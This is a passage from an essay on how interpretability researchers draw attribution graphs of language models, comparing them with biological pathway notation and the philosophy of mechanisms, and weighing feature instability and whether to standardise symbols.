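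Normalisation has a similar effect. If two activities are 3 and 4 and the model divides them by their combined length of 5, the results are 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling the 3 raises the length to about 7.2 and changes the results to 0.83 and 0.55. A graph with the length frozen at 5 would predict 1.2 and 0.8, which overestimates the rise in the first result and leaves out the fall in the second.

Behaviour also depends on thresholds. In the earlier invented example, a "say Austin" feature received 3 from Texas and 2 from "say a capital". If its threshold is 4, cutting the Texas input by a quarter lowers the feature's activation from 5 to 4.25, as a reader would expect from the arrow. Halving the input brings the total to 3.5, below the threshold, so the activation drops to 0.

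Lindsey and colleagues' interventions on the Dallas prompt ranged from negative values to eight times the original activity. The arrows in the graph don't predict how far changes of that size should move the probabilities.

Researchers could borrow the signal-response curve to find where a graph stops being reliable. They could vary the strength of the Texas features in small steps from −1 to 8 times normal and plot the model's score for "Austin" alongside the graph's prediction. A sudden jump in the score would suggest that some feature had crossed its threshold or that an attention head had shifted to different tokens.

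### Explaining the attention patterns

A graph with frozen attention also can't show why a head attended to "Dallas" in the first place. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). A head computes its score for a pair of positions by multiplying a "query" from the position that is reading with a "key" from the position it might read. If each is a sum of contributions from features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

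score = Σ *a*(i) × *b*(j) × *m*(i, j), summed over all pairs

Here *a*(i) is the activation of a feature at the reading position, *b*(j) is the activation of a feature at the other position, and *m*(i, j) is how strongly this head links them. In an invented example, if a feature for needing a place name has an activation of 3, a feature for American cities has an activation of 2, and the head links them with a strength of 0.4, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.4 = 2.4 to the score.

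That contribution explains where the head attends only if other positions don't get the same contribution. Attention depends on the differences between scores, so adding 2.4 to every position's score would leave it unchanged. Explaining the head's attention therefore means explaining why "Dallas" scored higher than the other words, which requires comparing several lists of feature pairs.

The lists are also long. With about 100 active features at each position, a single score has up to 10,000 feature pairs. A ten-word prompt has 55 pairs of positions that a head could connect, counting each word with itself, so one head could have 550,000 contributions. Researchers would have to prune and group these, as they already do with features.

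*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) also uses a substitute, but for attention heads. It trains a large set of simpler heads to reproduce the output of an attention layer, with only a few active at each position. As with replacing neurons with features, the substitute may work differently from the original.

Contributions from pairs of features are awkward to draw as ordinary arrows, because neither feature has an effect of its own. If the feature for needing a place name is inactive, the city feature adds nothing to the score through that pair. Kohn's notation allows a line to end on another line, which suits this case. A line from the place-name feature could end on the arrow that carries information from "Dallas", to show that the feature affects whether the information moves.

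The "National Digital Analytics Group" prompt would be a good test of these methods. If "National" mainly affects where the model attends, as Ameisen and colleagues suspected, features on that word should contribute strongly to the attention scores of the heads that copy the initials, and removing those features should change where those heads attend.

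## What a diagram must show to explain a mechanism

Biologists often say that a pathway map shows the mechanism behind some behaviour. Philosophers of science define "mechanism" more narrowly, and many accurate maps don't show one by their definitions.

Philosophers took up the subject because biology fit poorly with the standard account of explanation, in which scientists explain an event by deriving it from a law of nature. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), give the example of a fixed limit on how much ATP a cell can make from a given amount of oxygen. Even if this limit counts as a law, it doesn't explain why the limit exists. Biologists explain that by describing the chain of reactions that uses up the oxygen, in which the step that makes ATP occurs three times. Bechtel and Abrahamsen also searched article titles and found 302 containing "mechanism" and "protein synthesis",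 but none containing "law" and "protein synthesis".

### Parts, activities and organisation

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things such as proteins, and activities are what they do, such as binding or diffusing. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases a chemical that diffuses across a gap, binds to receptors and changes the voltage of the second cell. The organisation includes the entities' locations and the order, speed and duration of the activities.

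Machamer and colleagues insist on activities because words like "cause" and "interact" explain very little until someone replaces them with a more specific verb. For example, a person who knows only that penicillin cures pneumonia doesn't know what penicillin does to cure it, and so doesn't know the mechanism. In a diagram of the form A → B → C, the explanation depends on what the arrows stand for, and it has a gap wherever nobody can name an arrow's activity.

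By this standard, the arc from MEK to ERK on an Activity Flow map is incomplete because it leaves out the phosphorylation, which a Process Description map shows.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen similarly define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. In the heart, the chambers contract and relax and the valves stop blood from flowing backwards, and the heart pumps only if these operations happen at the right times. However, they worry that defining mechanisms by a start and a finish makes scientists think of them as linear sequences, when many respond continuously to the larger system around them.

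They also point out that the mechanism in a cell is not itself an explanation. People explain by representing the mechanism in words, equations or diagrams, and these representations can be wrong.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition have mostly tried to describe how scientists use the word "mechanism" rather than list necessary and sufficient conditions. None of these definitions is therefore a strict test, and a diagram can fit one better in some respects than in others.

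### The clock of the fruit fly

Fruit flies keep a daily rhythm of activity even in constant darkness, because some of their cells contain a circadian clock. A simple diagram of it is a loop:

*per* gene → *per* RNA → PER protein → PER in the nucleus ⊣ *per* gene

The last symbol stands for inhibition. The proteins CLOCK and CYCLE bind DNA near the *per* gene and make the cell copy the gene into RNA. The cell uses this RNA to make PER protein, which builds up slowly because the kinase DOUBLETIME marks it for destruction. The protein TIM binds PER and protects it. PER then moves into the nucleus and stops CLOCK and CYCLE, so the cell makes less *per* RNA. As the remaining PER breaks down, CLOCK and CYCLE start again. Each round takes about 24 hours.

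A database of protein interactions could describe the same clock with four pairs:

- PER and TIM
- PER and DOUBLETIME
- PER and CLOCK
- CLOCK and CYCLE

All four entries are correct, but the list doesn't describe a mechanism because it leaves out that PER inhibits CLOCK, that PER has to reach the nucleus first, and that hours pass before it does. A reader couldn't work out from the list that the cell has a daily rhythm. A longer list would have the same problem, which is one reason very large maps can explain so little.

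The clock also supports Bechtel and Abrahamsen's worry about starts and finishes, because a biologist could begin the explanation equally well with the gene or with the breakdown of PER.

### How diagrams help people reason

The paragraph describing the clock diagram contains all the information in the diagram. Perini, in *Explanation in two dimensions* (2005), accepts that words can express what biologists' diagrams contain, but argues that some of it would be too hard to understand in that form. Readers of the paragraph have to notice that the last step leads back to the first, whereas the loop is obvious in a drawing.

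One explanation for this is that a diagram keeps related information together, which is why Jones and Wolkenhauer (2012), whose argument Jones (2014) summarises, call diagrams "locality aids". The paragraph mentions PER when describing its production, its destruction, its partner and its effect. A diagram that draws PER once shows all of these around one symbol.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen emphasise space and time. A symbol's position can show where an operation happens or only keep separate operations apart. One dimension of the page can represent time, but that leaves only one for everything else. They also observe that scientists often read a paper's abstract and then turn straight to the figures, so the captions and text serve as commentary on the diagrams.

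Diagrams can also lead scientists to parts they don't yet know about. The biochemist Christian de Duve was studying a liver enzyme when an experiment failed. He remembered Albert Claude's diagrams of particles from cells clumping together in acid, and concluded that his enzyme was probably attached to some structure inside the cell. This led him to discover the lysosome, the compartment in which cells digest waste.

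The history of the fly's clock shows the same process over several years. In 1990, Hardin, Hall and Rosbash reported that *per* RNA rises and falls every day, and that mutations in the PER protein change this rhythm. They proposed that the protein somehow acts back on its own gene. A diagram of that proposal had an arrow from PER to the gene, but no one knew what activity the arrow stood for, and PER had no recognisable DNA-binding domain. Biologists therefore had reason to look for an intermediary, and by 1998 they had found CLOCK and CYCLE in flies. They also needed to explain the long delay, and TIM and DOUBLETIME helped them do so.

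In a study of diagrams in circadian clock research, Sheredos, Burnston, Abrahamsen and Bechtel (2013) argue that scientists use diagrams to reason, revising them as they go, as well as to present finished results. A vague arrow is useful in a working diagram if everyone knows it is vague, but in a textbook, without a question mark, it looks like an established activity.

### Does more detail make a better explanation?

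If a missing activity leaves a gap, it may seem that a diagram should include as much as possible. The argument goes like this:

1. To explain a phenomenon is to describe the mechanism that produces it.
2. The mechanism consists of all the parts and activities that help to produce the phenomenon.
3. A description that omits any of them omits some of what produces the phenomenon.
4. Therefore, of two accurate descriptions, the more detailed one is the better explanation.

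Machamer and colleagues clearly accept the first step. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the other steps, because a more detailed description may only add facts irrelevant to the phenomenon. Someone could add the weight of every protein to the clock diagram without explaining the rhythm any better.

Craver and Kaplan therefore defend the narrower claim that more *relevant* detail makes a better explanation, other things being equal. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast someone wants to explain. To explain why a fly has a rhythm rather than none, a biologist needs the loop and its delay. To explain why each cycle lasts 24 hours rather than the 19 hours seen in flies with one mutation of *per*, the biologist also needs to know how fast the steps are.

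The three-molecule model that oscillates or settles makes this difference exact. If X, Y and Z are *per* RNA, PER protein and PER in the nucleus, and all three have the same average lifetime, the loop begins to oscillate at *g* = 8. The equation (*λ* + 1)³ = −8 then has solutions *λ* = ±√3 i, which give a period of 2π/√3, or about 3.6 average lifetimes. A lifetime of 6.6 hours would give a 24-hour rhythm and a lifetime of 5.2 hours a 19-hour one. Changing all three lifetimes together doesn't affect whether the loop oscillates, so the lifetime is irrelevant to the first contrast, but it completely determines the second.

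Levy and Bechtel argued in 2013 that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Some behaviour depends on how the parts are connected and hardly at all on what they are, and an abstract diagram of the connections shows this. The clock of the bread mould *Neurospora* relies on a protein called FRQ, which is unrelated to the fly protein PER but also inhibits its own gene after a delay. A diagram of delayed negative feedback covers both organisms. A full diagram of the fly's clock tells the reader more about flies but doesn't show what the two clocks have in common.

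Jones describes a related kind of explanation, called topological, in which the phenomenon follows from the pattern of connections alone. A network without loops can't sustain a rhythm if each part settles when its inputs are constant. This rule holds for any molecules, so it comes close to a topological explanation.

Craver and Kaplan can accept most of this. If the protein's identity makes no difference to whether there is a rhythm, it isn't relevant to that contrast, and a diagram loses nothing by omitting it. The remaining dispute is whether the abstract diagram is better than a detailed one that contains the same loop, or only easier to use.

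Simon, Kunin and colleagues make a similar argument about machine learning in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They want a theory of how networks learn that gives up detail for insight, since a map at full resolution would be as big as the world and of little use. They expect this theory to be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability to be its biology. Their remark about maps supports leaving things out for the reader's sake, but it doesn't settle whether the full map would contain a worse explanation.

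### A signalling map and a three-node summary

Suppose a biologist has a map of EGF signalling with about 200 reactions, roughly the size of Oda's, and also a summary with only three nodes: SOS → MEK → ERK ⊣ SOS. Both are accurate. Which one explains more depends on the question:

| Question | Map of 200 reactions | Three-node summary |
|---|---|---|
| Why can ERK's phosphorylation keep rising and falling under a steady signal, instead of settling? | Contains the loop, among many other reactions | Shows the loop and little else |
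| Why does a cell without GRB2 respond poorly to EGF? | Shows that GRB2 links SOS to the receptor | Doesn't include GRB2 |
| Why does each rise and fall take twenty minutes rather than an hour? | No reaction rates | No reaction rates |

On the first question, Craver and Kaplan's rule gives the large map no advantage, because most of its extra reactions don't affect whether ERK can oscillate. Levy and Bechtel would prefer the summary, and they better explain what a reader gains, since someone who studied all 200 reactions might never notice which few matter. The summary fails on the second question by either standard. The biologist would need a simulation to answer the third.

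A biologist who offers the three-node summary as the explanation is claiming that the other reactions make no important difference, and that claim needs evidence. It could easily be wrong here, because the binding of MEK to ERK can make a cascade oscillate on its own. The summary has no symbol for that binding, so a biologist might credit the feedback from ERK to SOS with an oscillation that would continue without it. The biologist could check by blocking ERK's effect on SOS and seeing whether the oscillation stops. Someone who publishes the large map makes no claim about which reactions matter, which is partly why the map explains less.

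### What counts as a mechanism in a neural network

Interpretability researchers define "mechanism" more loosely. Barez and colleagues use the word for the organisation of a model's activations, its representational units, or the transformations applied to them, that together produce a behaviour. The "or" means that units without transformations could qualify, whereas Machamer and colleagues require both things and activities. A set of features that reliably appears before an answer would not meet their definition, because it includes only the things.

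Barez and colleagues treat a circuit as a description of a mechanism and distinguish two kinds. A capability circuit is a small set of components that can reproduce a skill, such as comparing numbers, across a whole dataset. A query-level circuit, such as an attribution graph, shows how features interact to produce the answer to one prompt. A mechanism is supposed to work in mostly the same way whenever the conditions are the same. A capability circuit comes with evidence that it works on many examples, but it may be only a set of attention heads, with nobody knowing what each one does. A query-level circuit has more recognisable parts and a clear sequence, but one prompt isn't enough to establish that the sequence is regular.

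In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain most directly what more is needed to get from an interpretability result to a mechanism. They argue that researchers tend to stop too early, and that neuroscientists made the same mistakes.

A network doesn't necessarily use all the information it contains. Researchers can often train a simple program to read a property, such as a sentence's grammar, from a model's activations, but models also encode properties they don't need for their task. A feature with a convincing label might therefore have no part in producing the answer.

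Researchers can show that a part matters by disabling it, but this doesn't show what the part does. When neuroscientists suddenly silence one area of a zebra finch's brain, they disrupt the bird's song, but if they destroy the area permanently, the song recovers. The sudden change apparently upsets other areas that the song depends on, so the first experiment alone would overstate the silenced area's importance. In language models, disabling an attention head can instead understate its importance, because later parts of the model sometimes compensate.

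Researchers who know what each part does still need to know how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to move, in which both halves of the brain hold activity that predicts the movement. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the end of the waiting period. Both results were needed to show that each side can maintain the activity and that one can restore the other.

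Hu and colleagues also want researchers to treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis. Separate training runs can produce different features that occupy the same regions of the model's activation space. In that case, the region may be a better part than the feature, and a diagram with one box per feature would be at the wrong level.

Their case rests mainly on precedents, and they don't test their principles on a new circuit or say how much evidence is enough at each stage. But the distinctions are easy to apply to an existing diagram and show quite clearly where it falls short.

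### The Dallas graph as a mechanism

The Dallas graph meets some parts of the philosophers' definition easily. It has a definite phenomenon, the answer "Austin", and definite starting and finishing conditions, the prompt and the output. In this respect it is better specified than many pathway maps. The other parts are less secure:

| Needed for a mechanism | What the graph and its tests provide |
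|---|---|
| Parts | Features in hand-made groups, which are a hypothesis; uninterpretable error nodes |
| Activities | The size and sign of each influence |
| Organisation | The order of layers and word positions, but not why attention connects one position to another |
| Regularity | Swaps with features for other states and countries |

The biggest gap is in the activities, meaning what one part does to another. An edge of +3 from a Texas feature to a "say Austin" feature records influence, much as a measurement might show that ERK's phosphorylation rises when there is more MEK. A biologist can also say that MEK attaches phosphates to ERK, but the edge doesn't give a corresponding verb for what the Texas feature does to the "say Austin" feature.

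One answer is that no further verb exists, because everything in a neural network is arithmetic, and the source's activity is multiplied by a weight and added. This is correct for the replacement model. Its features are real parts, the multiplication and addition are real activities, and with the attention patterns held fixed, the graph before pruning is close to a complete description of how that model produced its output. The graph describes a mechanism in the philosophers' sense, but the mechanism belongs to the replacement model, not to the network it stands in for.

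Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that the parts of a mechanism are often mechanisms themselves, and that a lower-level explanation doesn't replace a higher-level one. Chemical reactions in muscle explain how a heart chamber contracts, but a description of the heart still needs the word "contracts". Similarly, a diagram with boxes labelled "Texas" and "say Austin" must show an activity at the same level as the boxes, such as looking up a state's capital. Arithmetic could then explain, at a lower level, how the model does the lookup.

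The Texas step comes closest to having such an activity, because swapping the Texas features for California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". But this result fits at least two roles. The Texas features might give later steps information about which state the question concerns, whatever the question is, or they might only promote the name of the state's capital.

The +3 on the Dallas graph is compatible with the Texas features either identifying the state or promoting its capital. Hu and colleagues recommend experiments for which the proposed roles predict different results. A researcher could again replace the Texas features with California ones, this time using the prompt "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is", to which the correct answer is Houston. The model should then answer "Los Angeles" if the features identify the state, whereas "Sacramento" should become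 more likely if they promote the capital.

The shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" has much weaker support as part of a mechanism. The graph shows that the Dallas features have a direct effect, but not what they contribute beyond the Texas features. They could trigger a memorised phrase or promote Texas cities in general.

It is also unclear how the shortcut and the Texas route depend on each other. A researcher could block each route in the original model, then both together, as the neuroscientists did with the two halves of the mouse brain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking either one lowers the model's score for "Austin" by 1 and blocking both lowers it by 6. Each route could then compensate for the loss of the other, and a diagram should show that. If blocking both lowered the score by only 2, the two effects would just add up, but the published arrows would look the same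 in either case.

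## Whether biological conventions can transfer to neural networks

A diagram that shows whether either of two routes is enough to produce "Austin" needs something like an OR symbol. Kohn's Molecular Interaction Map (MIM) notation and the Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN) both have one, along with many other symbols and rules that interpretability researchers could copy. The argument for copying them has four premises:

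1. Standard notation helped biologists.
2. The conventions that helped don't depend on chemistry.
3. Researchers can identify features as reliably as biologists identify molecules.
4. People will go on reading the diagrams.

If any of these is false, biological conventions are less worth copying. Even the evidence that standard notation helped biologists is weaker than one might expect.

### Did standard notation help biologists?

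Many databases and programs now support SBGN. In April 2024, SBGN's own list had 17 databases with maps in the notation, ten of which could export them as SBGN-ML files. Reactome offers all of its human pathway diagrams for download in SBGN (*SBGN Revamp*). The 2009 paper that introduced the notation, *The Systems Biology Graphical Notation*, has 711 citations in Scopus.

Uptake of SBGN's three languages is very uneven. All 17 databases on SBGN's list use Process Description (PD), the language of molecules changing state. Only one also uses Activity Flow (AF), and none uses Entity Relationship (ER), the language that descends from MIM. Two of the seven drawing programs listed support ER. Neither KEGG nor WikiPathways is on the list of databases, although SBGN says elsewhere that WikiPathways follows its guidelines.

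Authors of papers seem to have changed their habits much less. *Pathway information extracted from 25 years of pathway figures* describes 64,643 figures published between 1995 and 2019. Software could read the gene names in them, but extracting the interactions was harder because the graphics weren't standard. In 2016, *Modelling the Structure and Dynamics of Biological Pathways* reported that most pathway diagrams still followed no rules. Its writers were promoting their own graphical language, so they had a reason to describe existing diagrams harshly. But two years later, SBGN's supporters wrote in *Quick tips for creating effective and impactful biological pathways* that readers of published maps relied on long legends or, more often, on their own interpretation.

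MIM did worse. Kohn's group admitted in a project report for the 2007 fiscal year, available on the grants website Grantome, that few others used it, "presumably because of the effort required to learn the rules". The group had recently published a clearer guide with worked examples in a journal that cell biologists read. The group's colleagues who learned the rules reportedly found the effort worthwhile, but outsiders might not.

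Low uptake would matter less if SBGN maps were clearly easier to understand than informal ones. Published experiments that test this are hard to find. The closest is a study by Bourqui and Purchase, summarised in *Towards a hybrid user interface for the visual exploration*. They added biologists' drawing conventions to automatic layouts and found that people did no worse on related tasks. This is weak support for a standard meant to make maps easier to understand, because the study found no improvement and tested the layout of drawings rather than the meaning of their symbols.

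Some benefits for software also took a long time to arrive. Rougny, Ostaszewski and Sagatopam (2026) report in *momapy* that, 17 years after SBGN's introduction, no existing tool could automatically compare two maps. Their program can do this for PD and AF maps.

Standard notation has clearly helped biologists store and exchange maps. That it has helped them understand maps is plausible but mostly untested.

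### Which conventions depend on chemistry?

Some conventions would suit a diagram of almost anything, while others make sense only for molecules:

| Convention | What it relies on | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning per symbol | Agreement among users | Applies directly |
| Marks for uncertain and omitted steps | Authors who admit what they don't know | Applies directly |
| A link from each connection to its evidence | Someone having tested the connection | Applies directly |
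| Consumption and production arcs | Conserved matter | No equivalent |
| Compartments | Membranes that keep molecules apart | Token positions, in part |
| Complexes | Molecules that bind | Pairs of features in attention, loosely |

A membrane can keep two proteins from meeting, whereas token positions separate features in only one direction, because later positions can read from earlier ones but not the reverse. Pathway maps give complexes their own symbols because a bound pair of proteins can do things that neither does alone. In a neural network, features that feed into another feature usually just add their contributions, although attention scores depend on pairs.

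Biologists also use the conservation of matter to catch mistakes. If a map shows ERK gaining a phosphate and no molecule losing one, the author has left something out. Features don't obey a conservation law, but the edges into a feature in an attribution graph do add up to its total input. If a pruned graph shows edges of 3 and 1.5 into a feature whose total input is 5, the missing edges must contribute 0.5. A diagram could print that remainder beside the feature's box so readers could see how much the pruning had hidden.

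All 17 databases use the language most specific to chemistry of the three, which weakens the case that the general conventions produced most of the benefit. If biologists mainly wanted a precise way to draw reactions, interpretability researchers have little to gain from copying them.

A less discouraging explanation is that databases chose PD because their software made it convenient, whatever the merits of the languages. Eight of the 17 databases made at least some of their maps in CellDesigner, which already used Kitano's process diagrams, so PD was the easiest language for them to support. We can't tell from the adoption figures which explanation is right, so the claim that the useful conventions are the general ones depends on examining what each convention does.

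### Feature splitting

The set of features that researchers train for a model is called a dictionary. A larger dictionary often divides one feature into several, which is known as feature splitting. Suppose a small dictionary has a feature for Texas and another for law, and both are active on a passage about Texas law. A larger dictionary can include a feature that responds only to Texas law. Training penalises activity, so it favours using this one feature instead of two, and the general Texas feature may then be inactive on that passage. A box labelled "Texas" can therefore stand for different things in two dictionaries of the same model.

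Biologists also divide "ERK" into two proteins, but separate genes encode those proteins whether or not a map shows the division. With features, it is unclear whether the small dictionary, the large one or neither divides them correctly. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that such features are not the natural units of a model, because they change with the size of the dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) summarises that work and studies a related problem.

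### Dictionaries from different training runs

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ just because their training started from different random numbers. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2, an early language model, changing only the random starting numbers. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

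On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Many features reappeared nearly every time, while a smaller group almost never did.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used the same threshold on Pythia-70m, a very small model. They trained three dictionaries for each setting and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other dictionaries. They also cite a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose for a much larger model, Llama 3 8B.

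| Model | Features allowed to be active at once | Features that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | – | 30% shared by two dictionaries |
| GPT-2 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 64 | 75% on average |
| Pythia-70m (Lim and colleagues) | 64 | 64% in all three dictionaries |
| Pythia-70m | 128 | 56% in all three |
| Pythia-70m | 256 | 3% in all three |

In the last row, only 21% of the features were active often enough to study, but even among those, only about 16% were stable.

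A cosine of 0.7 allows two directions to differ by about 45 degrees, but the matches are better than this loose standard suggests. When Lim and colleagues checked whether matched features were active on the same tokens, the typical correlation was 0.90 for the two settings with fewer active features. The correlation was close to zero for a feature's second-best match.

These numbers would be alarming for a protein database. Suppose each of the 21 features in the hand-annotated version of Gemma's Dallas graph had an independent 75% chance of reappearing. A new dictionary would contain about 16 of them on average, with about a 0.2% chance of containing all 21. The real figures could be higher or lower, because these studies used sparse autoencoders, which reproduce a model's activity at one point, while Gemma's graph uses transcoders, which approximate how an MLP layer transforms that activity.

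### Does the instability matter?

One reply is that the features that matter most are the ones that reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns, and 39% of their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features.

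Researchers may be able to predict which features are stable without training many dictionaries. Lim and colleagues did this using six statistics of a single dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to those of its neighbours. Isolated features were less stable, the opposite of what they had expected. A diagram could use such predictions to mark the features least likely to reappear after retraining.

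Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different dictionaries occupy similar regions of the model's activation space. For example, in a three-dimensional region, one dictionary could have features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another could have features along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No feature in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none would count as a match, but both sets can describe every point in the region.

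Hu and colleagues' suggestion that regions may be better parts than features would be hard to apply here, because the unstable features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, measured by effective rank. A region that broad is far too large for one box, so someone would have to divide it into smaller regions that also reappear.

Better training may also make features more stable. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could clearly classify, the share that were stable rose from 15% after 50 million tokens of training to 76% after a billion. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports more similar dictionaries when a constraint ties the direction a feature reads from to the direction it writes to. It also claims that the dictionaries produced by an earlier remedy agreed only because they had started from the same values. Anyone who reports a stable dictionary should therefore say what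 the training runs had in common.

*PhysSAE* (2026) studied small networks trained to solve physics equations. Feature dictionaries trained from different random starts had little in common, but the locations of the causal effects were stable across separately trained networks. A diagram that shows where effects occur may therefore be more reliable than one that names every feature.

### What the dictionary misses

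Even a stable dictionary would leave out part of what the model does. An attribution graph represents that part with error nodes, one for each layer and token position. Ameisen and colleagues give these nodes outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader tracing an answer backwards has to stop at any error node they reach.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature has a total input of 5, with 4 from features and 1 from error nodes. The input from error nodes may depend on the word "Dallas" in the original model, but the graph can't show this. Suppressing the Dallas features in the replacement model for that prompt also leaves the error nodes unchanged, although the computation they stand in for might well have changed.

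Biologists' maps also have gaps, and biologists usually can't say how much of an effect comes from undiscovered molecules. An attribution graph can show exactly how much each error node contributes directly, which is one of the few advantages neural-network researchers have over biologists. A simplified figure that leaves out error nodes loses that advantage.

### Circuits made of neurons

Some researchers trace circuits through the network's own neurons instead of trained features. A neuron has a fixed layer and number, so everyone with the same model has the same neurons. Arora and colleagues take this approach in ADAG, which leaves the model's normal computation unchanged and simplifies only the calculation of influences. Its graph contains input tokens, neurons and output tokens, with no error nodes.

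Arora and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that neuron circuits are about as sparse as circuits made of trained features, so a diagram of a neuron circuit would not need far too many boxes. The boxes would still be hard to name, because a single neuron often has several unrelated functions. Arora and colleagues also found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For neurons in later layers, a short passage may not be enough to choose a name.

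The Dallas circuit seems to have the same outline whether its units are neurons or features. According to Arora and colleagues, neuron circuits in Llama and feature circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku show very similar steps. The researchers who traced the neurons knew the earlier result, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent discovery would be.

Features are therefore less identifiable than molecules, and neurons are identifiable only within one model. This matters more for combining diagrams than for reading one. SBGN requires a label to be unique only within its own map, so a reader can follow a single attribution graph even if its features appear in no other graph. But features have no shared database entries like those for proteins, so researchers can safely combine graphs only if the graphs share a dictionary or use neurons from the same model.

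### Evidence that readers can rerun

The one clear advantage of diagramming neural networks rather than cells is that the evidence is easier to check. A reader who doubts a paper cited in Kohn's notes needs a laboratory to check it. In a neural network, researchers can record every activation on a prompt, change any of them, and repeat the test as often as they like. A note on an attribution graph could include the command that reruns the experiment, or record that an edge is missing because its calculated value was near zero.

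Outsiders get these advantages only if they have access to the model. Anyone can download Gemma-2-2B and repeat an intervention on it. Anthropic hasn't released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so most readers of the original Dallas graph have to trust the published results, just as readers of Kohn's notes do.

### Will people still read the diagrams?

In Patel and colleagues' search through Wikipedia prompts, language models annotated 1,000 graphs and chose ten for people to look at. If this becomes normal, people will see about one graph in a hundred. Designing symbols for human readers may then seem like wasted effort, because a program needs a well-defined file and isn't affected by the shape of an arrowhead.

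The opposing view is that a person who checks a few graphs needs stricter notation than the person who made them. Researchers who spend two hours grouping features know which boxes were doubtful, but someone who opens a graph that a program annotated has to find out from the diagram which names a language model wrote and which arrows anyone has tested. Biologists who read another laboratory's map also have to rely on the diagram for this kind of information.

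Such checks are still necessary. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study in which features trained on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, still received plausible automatic descriptions. Arora and colleagues scored human and machine labels for the Dallas circuit by how well the labels predicted which words influence each group. The average scores were almost identical, at 0.78 and 0.77, but for the "say Austin" group, the most important box in the diagram, the human label scored 0.67 and the machine label only 0.44.

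Checking has to be quick to be very useful, because it takes many graphs to show that mistakes are rare. If someone checks ten randomly chosen graphs and finds no mistakes, as many as 26% of all the graphs could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. After 100 graphs without a mistake, that limit falls to about 3%. Checking 100 graphs at an hour each takes 100 hours, and notation that cut the time to 15 minutes per graph would save 75 hours.

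Clear conventions also make diagrams easier for software to interpret. The figures that software interpreted poorly were hard to use partly because they followed no standard. Today's language models may read such images better, but they can't recover distinctions that the author didn't make.

Notation is therefore still useful with automation as long as people are responsible for checking the results, but its purpose changes. Checkers need marks that show where a label came from and whether anyone has tested a connection more than they need a large choice of arrowheads. If people stop checking, there will be little reason to standardise anything except the files.

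### Standardise now or wait?

Supporters of an early standard can argue that agreement should be easier now, while few programs exist, than after each has users with their own habits. Some groups trace features and others trace neurons, and they prune and label their graphs differently. Researchers are starting to need comparisons between the two kinds of graph. Patel and colleagues, for example, have run their method on both for the same 100 questions. Biologists agreed on a standard only after several notations were in use, and many authors kept drawing as before.

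Delaying a standard also loses information. If nobody records which dictionary a graph came from, or that a language model named the graph's boxes, adopting a standard later won't recover those facts.

The case for waiting to standardize a notation is that researchers haven't agreed on which parts of a network to draw. A notation written for Ameisen and colleagues' method in March 2025 would have had boxes for features and arrows for the effects features have on each other when attention patterns are held fixed. Later that year, researchers at the same company explained attention through pairs of features, which those arrows don't represent well. By 2026 others were building circuits from neurons, or suggesting that regions of activation space might be better parts than features. Ameisen and colleagues think better methods than theirs are likely. A standard with a symbol for each feature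 could encourage people to keep drawing features after researchers have found better parts.

Experience with SBGN gives another reason to wait. By the time Freeman, Raza and colleagues published *The mEPN scheme* (2010), they had spent more than four years drawing pathways and refining their own notation. They supported a common standard but couldn't fully support SBGN's first rules for process diagrams. They found that drawing every protein in a complex separately was a lot of work and could make the map less clear, and that the many arrowheads were hard to remember. Most of SBGN's process symbols also didn't show what kind of process they stood for, so Freeman and colleagues used 31 labelled ones instead.

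They based these objections on their own mapping work, much of it by master's and doctoral students, and a lack of software at the time caused some of the trouble. But people notice these problems only after drawing large maps, and interpretability researchers have little comparable experience with any shared notation. MIM also shows that a carefully designed notation can fail because few people want to learn it.

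On balance, it makes sense for researchers to wait before agreeing on a full set of symbols, but to start keeping records now. Features and neurons both have an index, an activation and a history of experiments, so researchers can record these without deciding which is the better unit. Agreeing on symbols would make sense once separate dictionaries regularly led to the same diagram of the same behaviour. Before agreeing, researchers should also test whether readers who use the symbols predict the results of interventions better than readers who see plain arrows.
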